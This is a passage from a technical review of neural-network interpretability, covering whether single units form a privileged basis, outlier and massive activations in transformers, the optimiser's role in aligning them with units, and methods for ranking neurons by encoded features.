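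RMSNorm, which many language models use, divides all the units in a layer by the root mean square of their activations on that input, then multiplies each unit by its own learned gain. Multiplying one unit by 10 before this step increases the shared divisor and shrinks the other units by an amount that depends on the input, so in general no fixed change to the weights can compensate. A rotation leaves the root mean square unchanged, but *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* notes that the learned gains do not commute with it. Moving the gains into the next layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged and makes rotation possible again.

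Weight decay is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and it does favour a particular scale. Let a and b be the lengths of a unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors. Rescaling the unit by c changes its part of the penalty to

c²a² + b²/c²,

which is smallest when c² = b/a. At that point the two vectors have the same length. If h₃ had one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, multiplying it by 10 would raise the penalty from 2 to 100.01. The penalty has no such preference between rotations, because rotating the weights doesn't change the sum of their squares.

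Even without weight decay, training constrains each unit's scale. Rescaling a unit leaves the loss the same, so the gradient has no component along that change. Under gradient descent with very small steps, a² − b² therefore stays at its initial value, where a and b are the norms of the unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors. If the network starts with small weights, a² and b² stay close. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam don't guarantee this.

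Lampinen and colleagues report that the representation biases they found generally persist under weight decay. Weight decay restricts each unit's scale, so the variance gap between easy and hard features is unlikely to arise only because training left those scales free. Rescaling a trained network's units could still shrink the gap without changing the output, so the gap depends on how training sets the weights as well as on what the network computes.

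### Whether single units beat random directions

A network's architecture determines which axes it could favour. Whether trained networks have recognisable features along those axes has to be tested, and two early studies of image networks reached opposite conclusions.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared single units with random directions. The researchers found the held-out images that most strongly activated each unit, and the images that gave the highest weighted sum of activations along each random direction. In a network that read handwritten digits, the images for one unit shared a lower round stroke, and those for one random direction shared a lower left loop. Results were similar in AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on photographs. The researchers concluded that single units were no better than random directions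 for inspecting the layer.

They judged the images by eye and gave no score. Looking only at the top images is also a lenient test. If a layer's activations form clusters, the images furthest along a random direction will often come from a single cluster and look alike, even if the direction responds to many other things at lower values.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a count. They used images in which people had labelled the pixels with 1,197 concepts, such as colours, textures, objects and scenes. A convolutional unit produces a map of activations across the image, so the researchers marked the places where each unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared the marked area with the area of each concept:

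score = (area in both) / (area in either).

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. The layer's interpretability was defined as the number of different concepts with a detector.

Researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. After the rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. When they increased the rotation in small steps from none to the full one, the number of concepts fell as the rotation grew. If recognisable concepts were equally common in all directions, the count should have stayed about the same.

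The count may have fallen because a random rotation mixes the units' signals. Each new axis is a weighted sum of all 256 units, and the squared weights add up to 1, so each unit's squared weight averages only 1/256. If one unit closely tracks a concept, its signal is mixed with those of the 255 others.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) extended the study in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count fell in both. They also compared the best single units for five concepts with the best directions under a random rotation. For heads, the top images of the random direction looked highly consistent, but its score over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's. A direction can therefore have top images that look consistent and still follow the concept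 poorly on other images, which helps to reconcile the result with that of Szegedy and colleagues.

Zhou and colleagues also checked that the rotation had not destroyed information. They froze the lower layers of a scene network and retrained the upper ones, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy was 50.3% before retraining, 51.9% after retraining on the original activations and 51.7% after retraining on the rotated ones. They rotated the activations after the nonlinearity and just before a layer of weights, so those weights could learn to undo the rotation. Brown and colleagues got a very different result from retraining because they rotated the sums before the nonlinearity.

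A random rotation tests whether units match concepts better than typical directions do, but it cannot show that units are the best directions, because a search might find combinations of units that match the same concepts more closely. The count also misses any unit that matches a concept outside the list of labels, and its threshold of 0.04 includes units that overlap only slightly with their concept.

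Adding batch normalisation to the scene network considerably reduced the number of concepts that had detectors, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that normalisation helps the network rotate its axes during training. That explanation is uncertain, because batch normalisation treats each unit separately and so doesn't make all rotations equivalent. ResNet-152, which uses batch normalisation throughout, had detectors for more concepts than any other architecture they tested, though its layer also had far more units.

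### Matching units across networks

Another way to look for favoured axes is to train two networks separately and check whether the same units appear in both. This doesn't require a list of concepts, but it does require a measure that ignores the order of the units, which is arbitrary, and still detects rotation.

Many standard measures of similarity ignore both. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, therefore built one that pairs units. If rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i of one network and unit j of the other, their score is

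s = the largest possible value of the sum of Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ,

where the numbers Pᵢⱼ say how strongly to match each pair. They cannot be negative, and every unit within a network gets the same total amount of matching. When the networks have equal numbers of units, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

For the original and rotated three-unit layers, the best pairing matches h₁ with one of the E units (a correlation of 1), h₂ with the other (0.89), and h₃ with u (0.71). The score is 0.87, while a measure that ignores rotation would treat the layers as identical. Multiplying h₃ by 10 doesn't change the score, because correlations don't depend on scale.

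With simpler methods that let every unit take its best partner, a very wide network would look similar to almost any other, and two unrelated networks could each match perfectly with a third that contained copies of both. The equal totals prevent this, but they also force units without a true counterpart into a match. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (2026) shows that this can create spurious pairs and proposes leaving some units unmatched.

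Khosla and Williams found that units in deep layers matched across networks better than chance, in both artificial and biological networks. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report consistent axes between individual brains, between artificial networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. They suggest that these axes allow fewer neurons to be active at once and reduce the wiring needed downstream. Their conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it does not show how closely the axes match.

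Brown and colleagues found much less agreement when they paired the units of separately trained residual networks and measured how strongly the units in each pair varied together. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely improved the match, which stayed far from perfect. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. This may be because untrained units all respond to the same broad properties of an image, such as contrast, while training makes them more varied.

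These results are compatible because a match can be better than chance and still far from complete. The networks may share some units, or versions of them, without sharing the whole set. Early layers seem to influence which units a network learns. When Brown and colleagues gave two networks the same frozen first two blocks and trained the rest separately, the units in later layers matched much better.

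In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tried to test whether the axes themselves help performance. They trained 180 networks to classify small images while pushing one layer's units either towards or away from those of a reference network. For every layer tested, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. The researchers attribute this to nonlinear activation functions, which make some axes more useful than others.

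The matching score depends on the overall arrangement of a layer's activity as well as its axes, so the results may have another explanation. Pushing a network towards or away from a good reference may add or remove useful information. A stronger test would use a rotated copy of the reference as a second target, because the copy has the same information but different axes.

### Components that mature in order of variance

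Chen and Bonner (2026), in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, looked for a favoured basis in how networks develop during training. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and calculated the principal components of the fully trained network. Then they projected the activations from every earlier stage onto those components. The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one pass through the training data. Those with less variance developed later, and some were still changing near the end. Individual neurons did not divide into early and late groups.

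From this they conclude that principal components, not neurons, are the natural basis for understanding how the network learns and represents images. The order of development may well be real, and it held when they added spatial constraints that made similar neurons cluster together. But a made-up example with two units shows that the same pattern can appear in a network where single units are easy to interpret.

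Suppose one unit ends up detecting cats and the other dogs, each with a variance of 5. Both also respond somewhat to other animals, so their covariance is 4. The principal components are then their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, with variances of 9 and 1. Suppose also that after the first pass through the data, both units respond only to animals in general, with identical activations of variance 4.5. The sum component already has its full variance of 9, and the difference component has none, while each unit has 90% of its final variance. One component therefore gains its variance early and the other late, but the two units show no such difference, even though they end up detecting different animals.

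Zhou and colleagues saw something similar in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Two units both detected roads at first, and later one detected cars and the other aeroplanes. The timing also differed between units, as another was already detecting snowy mountains at step 2,446 of 300,000 in training. They followed only six units and tracked concepts instead of variance, but the example suggests that neurons can settle on concepts at different times even if their variance grows at a similar rate.

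At the end of training, a unit's variance is a weighted sum of the components' variances. If most units draw on many components, and a few large components dominate the sum, the units will tend to develop at similar rates. Randomly rotated axes would probably also lack distinct early and late groups. Without a comparison with random axes, the result shows that principal components differ from neurons, but not that neurons are a particularly poor choice of axes.

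Defining the components from the final network can also make small components look unstable during training. Suppose the final network has one component with a variance of 100 and another with a variance of 1, and that early in training the main direction of activity is tilted 10 degrees from its final direction toward the second component. The tilt produces a variance of 100 × sin²(10°), or about 3, along the second component, which is three times that component's final variance. The second component will look unstable until the first stops turning, even if its own signal was there from the start. A small component has almost no such effect on a large one, so the activations could appear to mature in order of variance partly because of how the researchers chose the axes. Components with nearly equal variances are also hard to tell apart, since small changes in the data can rotate them into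 one another, and many of the smallest components in a wide layer may have this problem.

The principal components also depend on the scale of the units. In the original three-unit layer, E accounts for 97% of the variance of the first component. When h₃ is multiplied by 10, H accounts for more than 99.9% of it, although the network's output is the same. Unlike the values of single units, the components' values do not change when the units are rotated.

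Chen and Bonner describe the early components as the most important features. The perceptron that Lampinen and colleagues analysed is a counterexample because its top components missed the hard feature. A component's variance may predict when it will mature but not how much the outputs depend on it.

Testing whether principal components are the natural basis would require a standard other than variance, such as whether the same dimensions recur in different networks. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions from varied networks and found that some were shared across architectures and training goals. Applying the same test to neurons, principal components and random rotations would compare them on equal terms. Removing individual directions from each set and measuring the loss in accuracy would show whether the network's outputs depend more on one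 set of axes than on the others.

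## Language models in which a few units hold most of the variance

Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for every token. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and usually call its units dimensions or channels. In many transformers, a few of these units have activations far larger or more variable than the rest, so they can dominate any measure that adds up activations across a layer. However, rescaling a unit can change the layer's variance shares without changing the network's output.

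### One token in a hundred

In a hypothetical layer of 768 units, 767 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The last unit is 1,000 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 10 and its mean square is 10,000, so its variance is 10,000 − 10² = 9,900. The layer's total variance is 9,900 + 767 = 10,667, and this one unit holds about 93% of it.

The outlier unit is 0 on every token except the special tokens, so dropping those tokens reduces its share of the variance from 93% to 0%. A feature that explains a fifth of the variance in each of the other units would then explain 20% of the layer's variance, up from 1.4%.

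The share also depends on the length of the texts. Suppose the outlier reaches 1,000 only on the first token of each text. In texts of 100 tokens, its share is 93%, as before. In texts of 4,096 tokens, its variance falls to about 244 and its share to 24%. Two researchers could therefore get very different results from the same network by cutting their texts to different lengths.

An outlier that never changes adds nothing to the variance, but it can still dominate a measure that doesn't subtract the mean, such as cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two activation patterns, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the last unit were 1,000 on every token, almost any two tokens would have a cosine similarity of about 1,000,000/1,000,767, or 0.999, however different their other 767 activations were.

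### Which units dominate cosine similarity

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each unit contributes to cosine similarity in four models from 2018 and 2019, all with layers of 768 units. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each unit,

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁/(‖u‖‖v‖) + u₂v₂/(‖u‖‖v‖) + … + uₙvₙ/(‖u‖‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of the pattern u. They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. When the two tokens are independent, the expected value of uᵢvᵢ is the square of unit i's mean. Apart from the effect of the lengths, a unit's contribution therefore reflects how far its mean is from zero and not how much it varies.

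| Model and layer | Average cosine similarity | Share from the top unit | Share from the second unit | r² without the top unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 13% | 0.82 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.3% | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 26% | 0.57 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

In XLNet's last layer, the top unit had a mean of 180, while the other units averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two older models with one fixed vector per word had no such outliers, and no single dimension contributed more than 11% of the average similarity between their word vectors.

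A large constant raises every similarity without changing which pairs are most alike. Timkey and van Schijndel checked for this by removing the top unit and correlating the new similarities with the old ones. The last column of the table shows the squared correlation. It was close to zero in BERT and XLNet, so a single unit largely determined which tokens looked alike. In GPT-2 it was still 0.82 with one unit removed but fell to 0.23 with three removed. GPT-2's top unit may have added mostly a constant, or the other outliers may have varied along with the top unit.

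Euclidean distance is more closely related to variance, because the mean squared distance between two random tokens is twice the layer's total variance. Each unit's share of that mean squared distance therefore equals its share of the variance. In GPT-2's ninth layer, distances hardly changed when the researchers removed the unit with the most variance (r² = 0.99), but removing the top three left almost no relation to the original distances (r² = 0.002). For RoBERTa and XLNet, the paper gives the same values for distance as for cosine similarity in every layer. This is probably a copying error, so only the GPT-2 and BERT distance results are reliable.

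The outliers responded mainly to full stops and the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

### Setting outliers to zero

Timkey and van Schijndel also set single units to zero, one late layer at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the units that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a unit's contribution to cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

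Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found much larger effects in *BERT Busters*. They looked for outliers in the weights of layer normalisation, which standardises each token's activations and then applies a learned scale and offset to each unit. In BERT's base version, two units had extreme scales and offsets in at least half of the layers. Setting these units' scales and offsets to zero throughout the network changed only 48 weights but raised BERT's loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling two random units instead gave a loss of 2.31. In RoBERTa, disabling two outliers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

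Different tasks depended on different outliers. After fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), disabling one of BERT's two outliers lowered its score by 23 points on judging how similar two sentences are and by 2 points on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Disabling the other lowered the scores by 4 and 22 points, respectively.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the outliers in every layer. When they disabled them only in BERT's last layer, the model worked almost normally, and the damage grew as they included earlier layers. An outlier can therefore matter a great deal when later layers use it, even if disabling it in the last layer has little effect.

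The fine-tuning results also show that BERT's remaining units could support the tasks without the two outliers once training had adjusted the weights. Disabling both outliers before fine-tuning, instead of after it, lowered scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points.

However, setting a unit to zero can harm the model in two ways. If the unit is usually close to 180, the model may fail because itloses information the unit carried about the text, or because later layers need a constant of 180 and have never received zero. Setting the unit to its usual value instead separates these explanations, because it removes the information but keeps the constant.

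### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) defined a massive activation as a value above 100 that is at least roughly 1,000 times the median size in its layer. In the 2023 model LLaMA2-7B, these values appeared in just two units, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median size was about 0.2.

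| Change to LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting at most four activations in one layer to zero ruined the model, as measured by perplexity (how poorly it predicts the next token), but fixing them at their usual values did no harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, constants that the model needs but that carry no information about a particular text.

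A unit can have a very large variance and still be constant within each kind of token. In the made-up layer, the outlier is always 1,000 on special tokens and always 0 on the others, so its variance is 9,900 over all tokens but 0 within each group. All of that variance distinguishes special tokens from ordinary ones, and none depends on what the text is about. A researcher who wants to remove only the information the unit carries about the text must therefore replace its value with its mean for that kind of token. Replacing it with the overall mean, 10, would do nearly as much damage on special tokens as setting it to 0.

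These massive activations differ from what earlier researchers called outlier features, which are units that are large on most tokens. Using a standard definition, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of them was a unit with massive activations.

### Normalisation and attention sinks

Many transformers normalise the residual stream before passing it to a layer, which can make an outlier's share of the variance much smaller in the layer's input than in the residual stream. On a special token in the made-up layer, the root mean square of the activations is about 36. RMSNorm divides every activation by this number, which reduces the outlier to about 28 and the others to around 0.03. On ordinary tokens the divisor is about 1, so the activations barely change. Before any learned scaling, the outlier's variance falls to about 7.6, and its share of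 the layer's variance falls from 93% to 1%.

Normalisation also makes all special tokens look nearly identical, because the outlier is so much larger than the other values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports this in the Llama and Qwen model families and connects it to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much more attention than their content seems to justify.

Attention lets a token collect information from itself and earlier tokens. Each attention head gives these tokens weights that must add up to 1, even when none of them is useful. In that case, the head can avoid doing harm by putting most of its weight on a token that contributes nearly the same small amount every time. The first token works well for this because every later token can attend to it, and a massive activation makes its contribution almost constant. When Sun and colleagues gave each head in a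 small GPT-2 an extra learned constant to attend to, training no longer produced massive activations, and the model performed equally well.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, removed the need for a sink by adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into weights:

weight on token i = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + exp(x₁) + … + exp(x_L)).

If 100 tokens all score −10, the ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 1%. With the extra 1 in the denominator, their weights add up to about 0.5%, so the head can put almost no attention on any token. This change reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46% to 4%, but outlier units remained. Attention sinks may explain extreme values on the first token, but they don't explain units that are large throughout a text.

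*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment in which weakening the training signal through part of the attention mechanism suppressed massive activations while the sinks remained. Massive activations are therefore not the only way to produce a sink.

According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the large values emerge in one layer instead of building up gradually. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single input to one layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately, controls whether they appear. Once that input passes a certain level, a few columns of the network's weights that already have the shape of a massive activation dominate the output.

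*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations in Gemma 3 exceeded the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold (about 65,500) and produced infinite values.

### Why outliers line up with single units

None of this explains why the large values fall on single units. Apart from normalisation, layers read from and write to the residual stream only through weight matrices, which can compensate for a rotation. An outlier could equally lie along a direction spread over all 768 units. In the made-up layer, it would then add only about 36 (1,000/√768) to each unit on the special tokens.

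In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They measured each token's kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of its activations' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher when a few values are extreme. A special token in the made-up layer has a kurtosis of about 765, but a random rotation would bring it close to 3. High kurtosis therefore suggests that activations line up with units.

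The researchers first replaced layer normalisation with a version that treats all directions equally. The extreme values remained, so layer normalisation's separate scale for each unit was not the cause. The researchers then rotated the trained model's weights, which barely changed its loss. This ruled out rounding while the model runs as the cause.

Finally, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all the layers shared one rotation, the outliers appeared along the axes in which the layers computed, and the residual stream's kurtosis was about 3. When every connection had a different rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. Both models performed as well as the original, so transformers can learn without outliers aligned with units.

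The remaining possible cause was the optimiser, Adam. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If two weights have steady gradients of 3 and 1, Adam changes both by the same amount, while plain gradient descent changes the first three times as much. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (√2, 2√2). Adam again takes equal steps along the two new axes, but together these steps change only the first of the original weights. Adam's updates therefore depend on the choice of axes, unlike those of plain gradient descent. Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the likely cause but did not claim to have proved it.

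Kaul and colleagues measured a kurtosis of 140 in GPT-2 models trained with Adam and about 3 in those trained with plain gradient descent. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports a similar result in a much smaller model. Plain gradient descent also trained Kaul and colleagues' models more slowly and less well, so the lack of outliers might have been a sign of poor learning. They therefore built a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before calculating its running averages. Combined with the changed softmax, it reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without reducing performance. This is strong evidence that Adam's scaling of individual weights causes much of the alignment.

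Many newer models use a different optimiser. According to *DGA-Muon* (2026), developers of the Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models have adopted Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Muon rescales whole directions of a weight matrix's gradient instead of individual weights. If Adam causes outliers to align with units, models trained with Muon should have fewer of these outliers. They may still have some, because developers usually keep Adam for the embeddings, the weights that write each token's first values into the residual stream.

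*S2D* (2026) concludes from the evidence on Adam that extreme magnitudes are mostly a product of the optimiser and not functionally necessary. This is compatible with the damage that Sun and colleagues caused by setting the extreme values to zero, because a network may depend on outliers that a different training procedure could have avoided.

### Frequent words and task information

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied outliers in the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ranked every activation in the layer by size, across 50,000 passages, and called a unit an outlier if its median activation was in the top 1%. Each model had 4 to 38 outliers among several thousand units. Most of these units were not outliers in earlier layers.

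Setting the outlier units to zero reduced next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units changed accuracy by at most 0.1%. In two models, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, zeroing the outlier units also hardly changed accuracy.

In five of the eight models, the outliers pushed predictions towards frequent words. When the researchers kept only the 36 outliers in Pythia-12B and set all the other units to zero, the model predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the". With 36 random units instead, it predicted about 7,254. The outliers added about 5 points to the score for "the" whether or not it was appropriate, and the other units had to outweigh them in contexts where the full model correctly predicted another word, such as "States".

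Macocco and colleagues compare the outliers to a constant term that makes frequent words the default prediction. Early in training, Pythia-12B overpredicted frequent words even though it had almost no outliers, so these units seem to have taken over something the model already did. The researchers set the units to zero rather than to their means, so their accuracy figures don't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from removing a constant. The units' steady contribution to "the" is better evidence that they act mainly as a bias.

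The best evidence that a high-variance unit can carry information about a task comes from *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023). They fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks with two possible answers. They then predicted the answer only from whether the activation of the unit with the most variance was above or below a threshold. For GPT-2, this was 91.7% accurate at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, compared with 91.8% for the whole model. At judging whether a sentence answers a question, it was 85.9% accurate, compared with 87.8% for the whole model.

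The rule failed on other models and tasks. BERT's accuracy on the question task fell from 90.1% to 69.7%. For Pythia-410M, the single unit matched the whole model on that task. But on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the unit reached only 47.7%, compared with 71.9% for the whole model.

A threshold on one unit is a simple probe, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the unit. Fine-tuning also trains the model to separate two answers, which may add information about the answer to an outlier unit that carried little of it before. But a constant unit could not have predicted the answers, so outlier units can carry task information after fine-tuning. For massive activations, the comparison with mean values suggests that they are better explained as a bias.

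### What standardising changes

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each unit before measuring similarity, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. To test this, they compared the models' similarities for 4,577 word pairs with people's ratings. Standardising improved the match in every model, except in BERT's early layers. The last layers had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, but after standardising, their similarities matched people's ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, or better.

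Subtracting the mean also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers had too much variance as well as large means. In the made-up layer, subtracting the mean would change the outlier's values from 0 and 1,000 to −10 and 990 but leave its variance at 9,900.

Standardising gives every unit a variance of 1, so the layer's R² becomes the unweighted average of its units' R² values. This discards all information about which units vary most, and noise in nearly silent units counts as much as any other signal. Standardising also removes the constants that massive activations supply, which is useful for comparing the meanings of words but would hide values that LLaMA2-7B needs to function.

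The outlier also remains unusual after standardising. In the made-up layer, its value is about −0.1 on most tokens and 9.95 on the special ones. It contributes only 1/768 of the layer's variance, but on a special token it still makes up about a ninth of the pattern's squared length.

The method works only because the outlier lies on a single unit. If the same large signal were spread evenly over all 768 units, each would have a variance of about 13.9. Standardising would divide every unit by the same number, so the direction carrying the signal would still hold 93% of the variance.

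## Ranking neurons by what they encode and by what the model uses

A unit can account for most of a layer's variance and still carry little of any particular feature. To find where a language model represents a feature, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, researchers rank the layer's units by their relation to that feature and study the top of the list. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared three such rankings in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They tested how well the top units predict the feature, and then whether changing those units changes the feature in the model's output. The ranking that was usually worst for predicting the feature was the best overall for changing it in the output. For a feature with two values, that ranking is the same as ranking units by raw explained variance.

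### Three rankings

The first ranking comes from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018). They trained a linear probe to predict a feature from all the units, then ranked the units by the size of their weights in the probe. During training they penalised the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to zero, and the squared weights, which spreads weight across correlated units instead of picking one. When a feature has several possible values, the probe has a weight for each unit and value, and Antverg and Belinkov averaged each unit's absolute weights.

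A large weight doesn't always mean that a unit carries the feature. In the three-unit layer, where h₁ = 3E, h₂ = 2E + H and h₃ = H, the decoder for H with the smallest weights was (−6h₁ + 9h₂ + 13h₃)/22. The weight on h₁ is almost half the size of the weight on h₃, even though h₁ contains no H. The decoder uses h₁ to cancel the E in h₂.

The second ranking uses a probe that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues introduced in 2020. The probe fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the activations for each label, then predicts the label that makes the observed activations most likely. A Gaussian fitted to all the units also gives the distribution for any subset of them, so the probe needs training only once. The method then picks units greedily, starting with the unit that predicts the feature best alone and repeatedly adding the unit that improves the prediction most.

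Antverg and Belinkov's own ranking needs no probe. If qᵢ(z) is unit i's average activation on words with label z, the unit's score is

rᵢ = sum over pairs of labels z and z′ of |qᵢ(z) − qᵢ(z′)|.

For a feature with two labels, this is just the distance between the unit's two averages.

### A good probe with a bad ranking

The researchers applied the rankings to multilingual BERT and XLM-R, two models trained on text in many languages. They used nine languages, including Arabic and Turkish, and 13 grammatical attributes, such as number, gender and tense. Not every attribute was available in every language. They tested layers 2, 7 and 12, each with 768 units, for a total of 156 configurations.

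Researchers usually judge a ranking by how well a probe predicts the feature from only the top units. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, did this for parts of speech in BERT. Their probe was 96.0% accurate with all the units. When they kept only the top 20% of units and set the rest to zero, it was 90.2% accurate. It was 28.5% accurate with a random 20% and 16.9% with the bottom 20%.

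However, this test used the same probe that had produced the ranking. The first pitfall Antverg and Belinkov describe is that such a result mixes the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. To separate the two, they tested every ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe. They also tested each ranking in reverse and a random order, for seven rankings in total.

In almost half of the configurations, the original rankings beat the random order, which beat the reversed rankings, as expected. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe, given enough units, was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe with its own best units. In other cases, the linear probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian probe with its own best units.

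Some of the Gaussian probe's accuracy came from memorising words. The researchers checked this with a control task that gives each word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. The Gaussian probe had a smaller gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task. Memorising helps particularly with parts of speech, because a language has few pronouns and other function words, and these recur constantly. The Gaussian probe did badly when few or no informative units had roughly Gaussian activations, and it was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common label.

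Comparing rankings with the same probe avoids this problem. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it used only a few units, but worse when it used more. The probe-free ranking usually did worse than both, but it was the most consistent across languages. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, its top 100 units for grammatical number in Spanish and in French shared 70, while two random selections of 100 would share about 13.

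### Changing the top neurons

The second pitfall is that a model may not use the information a probe finds. Suppose an output computes H from the three-unit layer as h₂ − (2/3)h₁. The output needs h₁, which contains no H, but doesn't use h₃, which is a perfect copy of H. A ranking by encoded information would still put h₃ at or near the top.

To test whether the model uses the top units, Antverg and Belinkov changed them on every word that had the attribute and recorded which words the model then predicted. They did this in English, Spanish and French, for which they had software to analyse the predicted words.

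They first set units to zero. In most configurations, they could zero about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without causing more errors. Zeroing more units mostly made the model predict common words or punctuation. There was no clear difference between the rankings, and a reversed ranking sometimes did better than the original.

They then tried moving the activations towards the other label. To change a word from label z to label z′, they replaced each selected activation with

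hᵢ + αᵢ(qᵢ(z′) − qᵢ(z)),

where αᵢ falls from 8 for the top unit to 0 for the last. Lampinen and colleagues used a similar shift, across the whole layer, to flip the easy and hard answers. Here a change counted as a success only if the model predicted the same word with a different value of the attribute. If the attribute was tense, "makes" could become "made", but not "make" or "prepared".

For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 units chosen by the probe-free ranking produced the intended change in 37% of predictions and an error of any kind in 49%. Setting the same 50 units to zero produced no intended changes and caused errors in only 1% of predictions.

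The table shows some results for layer 12 of multilingual BERT. Each cell gives the rate of intended changes at the point where shifting more units stopped helping much, with the number of units in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Probe-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
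| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

In multilingual BERT, the probe-free ranking had the highest rate in 19 of the 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer. The linear ranking had the highest rate in the other five, including all three layers for English tense. In XLM-R, the probe-free ranking led in 11 combinations and the linear ranking in eight, with ties in the other five. The Gaussian ranking never came first in either model, although it had produced the best small sets of units for probing.

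### Mean differences and explained variance

Suppose a feature has the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Let a unit's average activation be m₁ when the feature is 1 and m₀ when it is 0, and let d = m₁ − m₀. A linear regression on the feature predicts m₁ in the first case and m₀ in the second. The unit's overall mean is pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀, so the two predictions lie (1 − p)d and −pd away from it. The variance of the predictions, which is the raw explained variance, is

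p(1 − p)²d² + (1 − p)p²d² = p(1 − p)d².

Because the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every unit, ranking units by the size of d gives the same order as ranking them by raw explained variance. For p = 0.5, the explained variance is d²/4, as in the earlier comparison of difference vectors.

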